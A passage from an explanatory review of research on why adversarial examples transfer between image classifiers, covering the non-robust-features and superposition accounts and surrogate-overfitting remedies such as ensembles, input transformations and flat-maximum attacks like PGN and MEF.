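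When images are relabelled at random, a classifier could still learn from a slight trace of a robust feature, a possibility that the researcher Gabriel Goh investigated. Suppose that a visible feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. Random new labels reduce the feature's average correlation with the label to zero, but pushing each image towards its new class raises the correlation to 0.1. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that always relabelling each class as the same other class prevents this. If every cat becomes "dog" and every dog becomes "cat", the correlation starts at −1 and the perturbation can raise it only to −0.9, so a classifier that relied on this feature would call ordinary cats dogs.

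The lower figure of 43.7% is the stronger evidence. In that training set, an animal's visible shape predicted the new label as reliably as the perturbation did, so the classifier could have learned to give every animal the next class on the list. But when Ilyas and colleagues tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on what people see.

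The result reversed when the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, which makes little use of non-robust features and so should put few of them in its perturbations. With the fixed new class, the new classifier gave the true class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time. With random new classes, its accuracy was 25.2%, which is still above chance and suggests that some robust features leak through Goh's loophole.

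The original result has held up well. The classifiers from the random and fixed versions scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a later set of test images, so they had not simply adapted to the standard test set. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2026. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even researchers who first doubted the findings later replicated and extended them.

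### Changing only the training images

A companion experiment tested whether removing non-robust features from the data would make a model harder to fool. For each CIFAR-10 training image, Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its second-to-last layer. They then gave the altered image the label of the training image it matched. Because the network relies little on non-robust features, the new training set should contain few useful ones.

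After ordinary training on this set, a classifier correctly labelled 85.4% of unaltered test images and 48.2% of images under a white-box attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. A classifier trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 4.5%. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no part of the standard method, such as the ResNet design or the training algorithm, produces adversarial examples regardless of the data. This matters for transfer because models with different designs often learn from similar data.

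However, the new images did not completely remove the weakness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the procedure and attacked with a much larger budget of 8/255 per pixel value, accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

### Do the architectures that learn the features also fall for the attack?

To test the link with transfer directly, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-class images made with ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary images. They also trained the same architectures normally and measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, the architectures that learn most from ResNet-50's perturbations should also be the easiest to fool with them. Architectures with higher accuracy in the first test did have higher transfer rates in the second.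 The pattern also held for targeted attacks, which counted as successful only when the second model gave the chosen label.

The test used a small sample of five architectures and one surrogate. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, noticed that VGG, an older convolutional design, learned far less from the perturbations than the others did. He also pointed out that the test measures how well an architecture captures ResNet-50's non-robust features in particular, so VGG might learn other non-robust features that ResNet-50 does not.

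Nakkiran challenged Engstrom and colleagues' theory in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) by constructing adversarial examples that, by design, did not transfer. New classifiers could not learn to recognise ordinary images from them. When Engstrom and colleagues added this result to their comparison of the five architectures, it fell close to the same trend line, which they took as further support for their theory. They accept that such examples come from flaws in a model, and claim only that non-robust features cause some adversarial examples.

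A later experiment by Waseda and colleagues examined in more detail which networks learn from which perturbations. They perturbed each image so that a ResNet-18 would assign it to one random class and a VGG-16 to another. They then trained new classifiers on the same perturbed images, labelled with either the classes chosen for the ResNet or those chosen for the VGG. They used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which also has ten classes but larger photographs, and the new VGG-16 included batch normalisation, which stabilises training.

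| Data set and labels | Accuracy of new ResNet-18 | Accuracy of new VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labels aimed at ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10, labels aimed at VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| STL-10, labels aimed at ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 25.4% |
| STL-10, labels aimed at VGG-16 | 53.7% | 56.0% |

With one exception, these accuracies are well above the 10% expected from guessing. A single image can therefore contain non-robust features of two wrong classes. This could explain why networks sometimes give the same image different wrong labels, which similar decision boundaries do not explain. One network may depend more on the "dog" features in an image and another on the "frog" features.

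The exception is the new ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which learned nothing useful from the labels aimed at VGG-16, while a new VGG-16 reached 71.0%. On STL-10, however, the ResNet-18 did better with the labels aimed at VGG-16 than with those aimed at its own architecture. The features that a network learns therefore seem to depend on the combination of architecture and data.

### What the view predicts

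If the view is right, attacks can transfer between two models that share no training images, provided their data has the same predictive patterns. Szegedy and colleagues met this condition when they trained networks on separate halves of MNIST. Changing the patterns should also change transfer. Tramèr and colleagues' marked digits fit this prediction, since transfer stopped once the data contained a feature that only the quadratic model could use.

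The same example shows why architecture should matter too. Engstrom and colleagues stress that models don't necessarily learn every feature in the data, and that some features may be learnable only by certain architectures. Transfer should therefore be highest between models that learn the same features easily, even if other models are just as accurate.

If models learn the same fragile features, a perturbation towards "cat" should contain features of cats, so a second model that misclassifies the image should tend to label it "cat" rather than some other wrong class. Waseda and colleagues found that most adversarial examples that fooled a second model did produce the same wrong label as on the surrogate. Across pairs of models, the rate of these shared mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall rate of fooling. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because shared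 mistakes make up most of the overall rate, but the view does predict their large share.

Liu and colleagues' targeted examples almost never produced the chosen label on a second model, which may seem to contradict this prediction. The feature view can explain this if a perturbation built on one surrogate mixes widely used features with others that only the surrogate uses. Building the perturbation on several models at once should then favour the widely used features. Waseda and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a VGG-16 as the target. With a ResNet-18 alone as the surrogate, 426 images produced the same wrong label on both networks. Adding a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, raised the number to 842.

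The number of images that failed to fool the ResNet-18 itself also rose, from 414 to 1,988, which Waseda and colleagues attribute to the loss of features that only this network used. Among the images that did fool it, the share that the VGG-16 gave the same wrong label rose from 9% to 28%. An attacker who wants transfer may therefore have to accept a weaker attack on the surrogate.

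## The view that models store features in similar ways

Ilyas and colleagues' theory concerns patterns in the data and does not explain how a network represents them internally. Some researchers argue that the weakness lies in this representation. In their view, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features therefore interfere with one another, and attacks exploit the interference. If so, networks that store their features in the same way would share weaknesses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work on superposition since Elhage and colleagues set out the idea in 2022.

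### Three features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations. The length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. Suppose that a layer has two dimensions but must record three features, such as "fur", "wheels" and "water". It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

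The layer stores an image by adding up these directions, each multiplied by the strength a of its feature. Later layers read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction. For fur, this gives

readout₁ = a₁ + a₂(v₁ · v₂) + a₃(v₁ · v₃) = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

The last two terms are interference. If an image contains only fur, at strength 1, the fur readout is 1, and interference lowers the wheels and water readouts to −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers all three features exactly. But if fur and wheels are both present at strength 1, both of their readouts fall to 0.5. Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one image.

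### Small changes that add up

Layers with hundreds of dimensions can store many features that overlap only slightly. Suppose a "cat" feature has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 400 others. An ordinary image with one or two of those features at full strength raises the cat readout by 0.1 or 0.2, and the network can cancel this by subtracting 0.2 before the ReLU.

An attacker can instead raise all 400 features by 0.025. Each adds 0.0025 to the cat readout, so together they add 400 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 1, which leaves 0.8 after the subtraction. The change has an L2 length of √400 × 0.025 = 0.5. A change of the same length to the cat feature alone would raise the readout by only 0.5. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the errors can accumulate because each layer passes its false activations to the next.

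### How the packing determines the attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation exploits interference best in a simple linear network. The network compresses an input x into activations h = Ex and gives class c the score w_c · h. To move the input from class s towards class t, an attacker wants to raise the difference between their scores. For a fixed L2 length, the best perturbation is

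δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the networks trained for the study, the evidence for each class c enters the layer along nearly the same direction, w_c, that the network uses to read that class. An attack that tries to change the class from s to t therefore changes the evidence for every class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s), even when c is neither s nor t.

For example, suppose the input has five numbers, each measuring the evidence for one class. Two networks arrange the five classes around a circle in two dimensions, 72 degrees apart, but in different orders. The table gives the best attack from class 1 to class 2 and, for comparison, the best attack on a layer with five perpendicular directions.

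| Change in evidence for | Five perpendicular directions | Network A, order 1-2-3-4-5 | Network B, order 1-3-5-2-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −1 | −0.69 | −1.81 |
| Class 2 | +1 | +0.69 | +1.81 |
| Class 3 | 0 | +1.12 | −1.12 |
| Class 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 5 | 0 | −1.12 | +1.12 |

On network A, the attack changes classes 3 and 5 more than the two classes it is meant to swap. On network B, the same changes to classes 3 and 5 exactly cancel the gain from classes 1 and 2, so the attack does not transfer at all, although the networks differ only in the order of the classes. Rotating all of a network's directions together would make no difference, because the attack depends only on the dot products between them. Stevinson and colleagues call this arrangement of directions the feature geometry.

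### From correlated data to shared attacks

In Stevinson and colleagues' explanation of transfer, correlations in the data shape the geometry, the geometry determines the interference, and the interference determines which perturbations work. They tested this on an artificial task. Each input held numbers, most of them zero, that counted as evidence for k classes, and the correct label was the class with the largest total. The network had to pass this information through m dimensions, usually fewer than k, but still labelled more than 95% of inputs correctly. The researchers could recompute the correct label after any perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

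PGD's perturbations closely matched the predicted ones. The average cosine between them was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. This match is limited evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because in a linear network Eᵀ(w_t − w_s) is the gradient of the difference between two scores. An effective gradient attack should therefore find something close to it whether or not features overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone does not show that superposition is the cause.

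The control experiments are more convincing. When m equalled k, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With m fixed at 2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues varied which classes' features tended to occur together. They expected networks to keep features that often occur together from interfering with each other, since that interference would do the most damage. For each condition, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and compared all 45 pairs.

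| Correlation in the data | Similarity of geometry (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes form a ring, and neighbours often occur together | 0.92 | 98% |

When features are uncorrelated, many arrangements work equally well, and the random seed determines which one a network learns. With the ring, there is almost no choice of arrangement. As with Tramèr and colleagues' marked digits, models can be accurate without sharing weaknesses, and here that was true even of models of the same type.

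These results support the chain, but they do not show that geometry causes transfer independently of gradient alignment. In this network, the dot products between features largely determine how each piece of evidence affects each score, so two networks with the same geometry compute nearly the same function and have nearly the same input gradients. The experiment shows that correlated data can force separately trained networks into the same geometry, which gives one reason for their gradients to align.

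### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class scores of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and other sets of photographs. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed towards each class in pixel space, and compared this with the pattern predicted by the last layer's geometry. They left out the original and target classes because those would match automatically. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car, for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

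On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two patterns fell from 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions to 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, a design with neither convolutions nor attention, showed the same decline. The geometry was also similar across random seeds, with a correlation of 0.99 at two dimensions and 0.80 at ten. However, these experiments did not measure how often attacks on one image classifier fooled another, and the rise from 5% to 98% was measured only on the artificial task.

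Other results from the same experiments suggest that the last layer plays a limited part. If its interference were the main weakness, widening it should make the classifier harder to fool, but the vision transformer's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose only from 11.5% with two dimensions to 13.8% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues infer that the vulnerability is not just a general lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range. That is fair, but most of the vulnerability must still come from somewhere other than the narrow layer.

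The shared geometry also disappeared when they took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The order of the classes varied at random between runs. They suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 confuse the same pairs of classes and arrange the classes accordingly, whereas the fine-tuned networks made almost no mistakes and so had no common pattern of confusion. This exception is important because many practical classifiers start from pretrained networks.

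### Does changing superposition change robustness?

Gorton and Lewis experimented with toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tried to reconstruct them. When they made the features sparser, the networks stored more of them, and networks with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they compared in detail, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

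The amount of superposition did not fully explain how vulnerable networks were. Vulnerability dropped when networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements are less vulnerable than others.

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real classifier, so they compared ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. They fitted sparse autoencoders to these networks. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that approximates a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues object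 that other differences between the networks might also affect reconstruction.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) got a different result with another measure. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, they estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads across an autoencoder's directions. Adversarial training tended to lower this number when the task was hard or the network narrow, but to raise it when the task was easy or the network wide. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. If both measures are sound, a network can become more robust while storing more features in the same space. However, both rely on autoencoders, and Bereska and colleagues warn that training the autoencoder with different settings can give different counts for the same network.

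### The same function with different activations

Attacks can also transfer between networks whose activations are very different. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which change a layer's activations directly. Suppose one network stores a value in the first of two activations and reads it from there, while another stores the same value in the second. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally, but adding 1 to the first activation changes only the first network's output.

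Their proof generalises this example. Let one network compute f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its list of activations. Let another have activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. If the attacker adds δ to the image, the second network's output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x + δ)) = w · φ(x + δ)

Q cancels, so the attack does the same damage to both models. If the attacker instead adds d to the activations, the first output changes by w · d and the second by w · (Qd), which are usually different. When Q is a random rotation, the second change is as likely to help the target as to harm it. For the strongest attack of a given L2 length, the second change is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large as the first in a layer with H dimensions, or 3.5% as large when H is 512.

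Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. They looked for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. Image perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to build them. Activation perturbations worked on the attacked networks but rarely on new ones, with some exceptions at the first layer, where activations may have diverged less. Building the attack on up to seven networks did not help. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget was about four times the usual 16/255, so the success of the image attacks is weak evidence about faint perturbations. The researchers found the same broad pattern in language models, where changes to activations transferred mainly between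 models with closely aligned activations.

Stevinson and colleagues' theory and Gupta and colleagues' proof both predict that image attacks will transfer between rotated copies of a network, because a rotation preserves the dot products between features. But Q can also stretch a layer and change those dot products, and image attacks still transfer perfectly. Transfer therefore does not require similar geometry, although similar geometry is one way for networks to end up with similar functions. Gupta and colleagues assume that the functions are identical, so they do not explain why separately trained networks learn functions similar enough for attacks to transfer.

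### A rival to the data account or its mechanism?

In the data account, Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the feature itself. In the superposition account, Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature may be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to link non-robust features to superposition. Elimadi gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, whereas ordinary networks kept all 100 features at two of those levels. Dropping non-robust features would leave fewer to pack, and so less superposition. But the experiment's design made the loss of the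 weak features hard to avoid, because a weak feature never exceeded 0.2 and the attack's budget, a tenth of the average input's length, works out to more than four times that.

The main experiment behind the data account, training on relabelled adversarial images, does not rule out superposition either. In network A, the average of the attacks that push the other classes toward class 2 raises the evidence for class 2 more than for any other class. A new classifier could therefore learn something true about class 2 from such perturbations, even though each one also contains irrelevant changes.

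Still, non-robust features and superposition can each make a model vulnerable without the other. The two-number classifier used earlier to illustrate non-robust features is easy to fool even though it has a separate dimension for each feature. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, a wide enough network resisted every attack and the weakness appeared only when the layer was too narrow, so the inputs contain no pattern that is fragile in itself. They therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

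The two accounts are easier to combine on transfer, because both attribute the similarity between networks to their data. Superposition may well be part of why networks trained on shared data have similar weaknesses. For large classifiers, however, the data account has stronger evidence. Ilyas and colleagues measured transfer between five architectures on real photographs, while Stevinson and colleagues linked transfer to feature geometry only in small networks with known features.

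## The view that poor transfer is overfitting to the surrogate

Accounts based on shared gradients, fragile data patterns and feature storage try to explain why different models share weaknesses. The overfitting view takes some shared weakness for granted and tries to explain why one attack exploits it better than another. On this view, an attack can transfer poorly because its perturbation fits the surrogate too closely. This is a claim about the perturbation, not the network. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued against a different idea, that networks are easy to fool because they overfit their training data.

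This view and its remedies are based on an analogy with ordinary training. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sets out the analogy.

| Training a classifier | Building an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Pixel values |
| Training data | Surrogate model |
| Test data | Target model |
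| More training data | More surrogates |
| Altered copies of the training images | Altered copies of the attacked image |
| Flat minimum of the loss | Flat maximum of the loss |

Crafting adversarial examples on one surrogate is like training a classifier on a single example, so some overfitting is to be expected. But the usual guarantees for training assume that training and test data come from the same source, and surrogates and targets aren't random draws from one population of models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* that the analogy lacks concrete evidence. To support it, they offer a test on seven target models, in which those with a higher loss on the adversarial examples also misclassified more of them, but this is close to true by definition.

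### More steps, less transfer

The overfitting analogy fits a puzzling result in the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled the surrogate 49.2% of the time, and the ten small steps of I-FGSM raised this to 99.6%. Yet the mean success rate on the seven undefended targets fell from 28.5% to 19.6%. It fell on every target, for example from 54.6% to 36.5% on VGG-16. Clean error contributes to all these rates, but both attacks were tested on the same targets and images, so clean error does not explain the drop.

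On the overfitting view, I-FGSM follows small bends in the surrogate's loss that other models do not share. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so it cannot follow them. However, FGSM also changes the image more, moving almost every pixel value by the full 16. I-FGSM's ten steps of 1.6 add up to 16 only where the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign is positive in seven steps and negative in three, the pixel value changes by only 6.4. Some of FGSM's advantage on other models may therefore come from its larger perturbation.

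Transfer also doesn't keep falling as the number of steps grows. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) doubled the steps from 10 to 20 for a range of attacks, and the success rates changed by less than 1%. Most of those attacks already included some protection against overfitting, such as momentum. In the benchmark, adding momentum to I-FGSM raised the mean success rate on the seven targets to 34.3% and left success on the surrogate at 99.9%. So an attack can fit the surrogate almost perfectly and still transfer better than FGSM.

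### Attacking several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues proposed the ensemble attack in 2016. They averaged the probabilities that several surrogates gave to each label and attacked the average. Dong and colleagues later averaged the models' losses or their logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If surrogate k gives the list of logits zₖ(x), the attacker computes

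z(x) = (z₁(x) + z₂(x) + … + z_K(x)) / K

J(x, y) = −log( exp(z_y) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) )

where z_y is the averaged logit for the true label and the sum runs over all labels. The attack then uses the gradient of J as if it came from a single model.

The benefit is easiest to see when the attacker averages the losses, because this also averages the gradients. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, with the private parts perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The cosine between two models' gradients is then 0.1. Averaging four surrogates keeps the shared part and halves the length of the private part to 1.5, which raises the cosine with the target's gradient to 0.18. Adding more surrogates cannot raise it above 0.32, because the target's gradient has a private part too. If the models shared nothing, the cosine would stay at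 zero.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested logit averaging with three networks from the Inception family in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*. Momentum attacks on a single surrogate fooled ResNet-101 between 49.0% and 51.5% of the time, and attacks on all three together fooled it 66.8% of the time. In the benchmark, adding VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 as surrogates raised the mean success rate on the four vision transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%, although none of the surrogates was a transformer.

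The models in an ensemble need to differ from one another. Ghost Networks, which randomly alters a network to make many versions of it, fooled ViT 18.2% of the time, compared with 32.2% for the plain ensemble. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to the similarity of the versions.

### Altering the image before each gradient

People who train classifiers often add altered copies of images to the training set so that the network does not rely on accidental details. Similarly, attack designers randomly alter the image under attack at every step and compute the gradient on the altered copy, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image.

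Even simple changes to the image improve transfer. The Diverse Inputs Method, which randomly resizes and pads the image, raised the benchmark mean of the momentum attack from 34.3% to 50.9%. Cutting the image into blocks, then shuffling and rotating them, raised it to 84.5%. Other methods change the image's frequencies instead.

The results for DeCoWA, an attack that bends the image elastically, fit the idea of overfitting especially well. DeCoWA fooled its own surrogate, ResNet-50, 92.6% of the time, but it did better on all three other convolutional networks, with 98.7% on VGG-16, 97.7% on MobileNet-v2 and 94.2% on Inception-v3. The bending seems to have reduced success on the surrogate slightly and increased it much more on other models.

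### Why a flat maximum might survive a change of model

Researchers have observed that networks often do better on new data when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Ge and colleagues applied this idea to attacks, proposing that an adversarial example transfers better if the surrogate's loss is high both at the example and all around it.

Imagine that an attacker can move an image along a line, and that x is its position. The surrogate's loss has two peaks:

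sharp peak: J = 10 − 50(x − 2)²

flat peak: J = 8 − 2(x − 6)²

Suppose the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted slightly along the line, and that the target gives a wrong label whenever its loss is above 5.

| | Image at the sharp peak (x = 2) | Image at the flat peak (x = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the surrogate | 10 | 8 |
| Loss on a target shifted by 0.1 | 9.5 | 7.98 |
| Loss on a target shifted by 0.4 | 2 | 7.68 |

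The sharp peak is better on the surrogate, but with a shift of 0.4, only the image at the flat peak still fools the target. The two are equally good at a shift of about 0.2, so the flatter, lower peak is better only if the models differ by more than that.

The example assumes that the target has the same peaks in roughly the same places. If the target had no peak near x = 6, flatness on the surrogate would not help. The theory in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) links flatness to better transfer under a similar condition, that the attacker also controls the difference between surrogates and target. The paper's attack therefore looks for flatness on a varied set of surrogates. It transferred better when it searched for the worst nearby point separately on each surrogate than when it used one such point for the whole set.

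### Three ways to look for flat maxima

Reverse adversarial perturbation, or RAP, dates from 2022. It judges an image by the lowest loss in its neighbourhood:

maximise over x′: the minimum of J(x′ + n, y) over all n with |nᵢ| ≤ r

Here x′ must stay within the budget ε, and r is the size of the neighbourhood. At each step, the attack first moves down the gradient to find a nearby point with low loss, then changes the image to raise the loss at that point. With r = 0.4 in the example, the lowest loss near the sharp peak is 2 and the lowest near the flat peak is 7.68, so RAP would select the flat peak. The inner search takes a lot of computation. Ge and colleagues ran RAP for 400 steps, most with ten inner steps each, while the other attacks took ten steps in total.

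Ge and colleagues' own attack, Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN), subtracts a penalty for steep slopes:

maximise over x′: J(x′, y) − λ · (the largest ‖∇J(x″, y)‖ for any x″ within ζ of x′)

In the example, the steepest slope within 0.4 of the top is 40 for the sharp peak and 1.6 for the flat one. With λ = 0.1, the sharp peak scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the flat peak 8 − 0.16 = 7.84.

Finding the steepest slope exactly is impractical for an image, and raising this score directly would require second derivatives. PGN approximates both:

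1. Choose a random point near the current image, up to 48 away in each pixel value, and compute the gradient g₁ there.
2. Take a small step from that point against g₁ and compute the gradient g₂.
3. Average g₁ and g₂. The difference between them shows how quickly the slope changes, which is what the penalty needs from the second derivatives.
4. Repeat this for 20 random points, average the results and pass them to a momentum step.

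Each step of the attack therefore takes 40 gradient computations instead of one.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF), which combines worst-case and average-case flatness. Worst-case flatness depends on the largest change in the loss or its gradient within a neighbourhood, and average-case flatness on the mean change. RAP and PGN target worst-case flatness. Qiu and colleagues ran four attacks on 100 images and compared gradients between successive updates after the success rate had levelled off. The similarity was 0.10 to 0.25 for the worst-case attacks and 0.38 to 0.88 for the average-case ones. They conclude that worst-case attacks jump between steep regions, while average-case attacks settle on mediocre plateaus. MEF averages the loss within small regions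 near the image, looks for the region with the lowest average, and raises that average. It also reuses gradients between stages to save computation.

The benchmark gives these results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. GNP is an earlier attack that also penalises the gradient's size.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Mean success on seven undefended targets |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% |
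| GNP | 100.0% | 42.7% |
| RAP | 99.9% | 58.4% |
| PGN | 98.7% | 75.7% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 86.7% |

MEF had the highest mean of the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, and PGN was among the best. Both lost very little on the surrogate.

All of these attacks vary the image, but models differ in their weights or design. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) therefore adjusts the surrogate's weights as well as the image to find flat optima. It averaged 80.9% in the benchmark, above PGN but below MEF.

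### Doubts about flatness

Fan and colleagues question whether a flat adversarial example must transfer well. They write the target's loss on an adversarial example as the surrogate's loss plus a difference D, and prove an upper limit on the average of D² for small perturbations δ:

average of D² ≤ M + (1 + C)‖δ‖² · S + 2‖δ‖² · K

M measures how much the two models differ on the unaltered images. S is the average squared slope of the surrogate's log-probability at the adversarial example, and K sums the sizes of its second derivatives, averaged over examples. C is a constant no larger than 1. A small slope reduces only S. In the two-peak example, the slope is zero at the top of both peaks, but the second derivatives differ, with sizes of 100 and 4.

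This is a good objection to measuring flatness by the slope at a single point. It is weaker against flatness in the ordinary sense, since most people would call a peak with small second derivatives flat. A high upper limit also does not prove that transfer is poor. Fan and colleagues' attack, TPA, penalises the average slope in a region around the image. They contrast this with earlier work that penalises only the slope at the image itself, but PGN's objective already covers such a region. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) likewise objects that RAP and PGN leave second derivatives unexplored, and adds them to its own objective. Qiu and colleagues instead conclude from their proof that average changes in the loss itself are the main source of transfer.

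Zhang and colleagues use "deceptive flatness" to describe a small flat area with sharp changes in the loss close by. RAP can get stuck there if its search radius or steps are too small, and PGN can treat the area as a broad plateau because the gradients there are small. Their remedy penalises both the largest drop in the loss nearby and the steepest slope. Taken literally, PGN's objective should already exclude large drops inside its neighbourhood, because the loss cannot change much where the slope is small everywhere. The problem must therefore arise because PGN checks only a few random points, or because the loss changes just outside the neighbourhood.

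Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, argue that existing attacks flatten the loss around the lowest nearby point but not along the path to it. They call uneven loss along this path the primary cause of poor transfer. Their attack follows a short straight line from the current image down the gradient, averages the loss at five points along it, and increases a weighted sum of this average and the ordinary loss.

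Their results do not support such a strong claim. On models other than the surrogate, the new attack beat PGN by an average of 1.8 percentage points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 1.3 with ResNet-50 and 0.9 with DenseNet-121. Both attacks used five random points per step, but the new one computed six gradients at each point and PGN computed only two. Tao and colleagues also found that transfer improved as they increased the number of random points, up to about 25, so the additional gradients alone might account for a gain of this size. Transfer was best on most targets when the path had a weight of only 0.1 to 0.2, and it declined at higher weights.

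Niu and colleagues raise a different problem, that searching for flatness can leave an attack on a lower peak. In their plots of the surrogate's loss, PGN reaches a flatter but lower maximum than simple random sampling does. They attribute this to the randomness of the samples, whose averaged gradient does not consistently point towards the highest part of the flat region. Their own attack places each sample at a random distance in the direction of the previous sample's gradient.

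### Is flatness the cause?

Attacks designed to find flat maxima transfer better in experiments, but this does not establish that flatness is the reason, because these attacks also change other things. Ge and colleagues tested the effect of flatness most directly by adding the slope penalty to plain I-FGSM, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The mean success rate on four other networks rose from 30.1% to 40.5% when they computed the second derivatives directly, and to 39.2% with an approximation that needs less computation. But the penalised versions also computed their gradients at a random point near the image, so the gain may not come from the penalty alone. Ge and colleagues note that the link between flatness and transfer lacks a theoretical explanation.

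The benchmark results are another reason for caution about the flatness explanation. GNP and PGN both penalise the gradient's size, but GNP's mean is 42.7% and PGN's is 75.7%. One important difference is that PGN also averages gradients over many random neighbours. GRA, an attack that averages over neighbours without penalising the gradient's size, reached 71.7%, close to PGN's mean. Averaging over neighbours can be seen as raising the average loss around the image, which Qiu and colleagues count as a form of flatness. On that definition, the experiments cannot separate the effect of flatness from the benefit of a steadier gradient.

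Plots of the loss surface do not settle the question either. Ge et al. and Tao et al. each show that their attack ends on a flatter part of the surrogate's loss surface, but each plot covers only two random directions around a single image. In a space with more than 100,000 dimensions, two random directions can easily miss the few in which the loss falls steeply.

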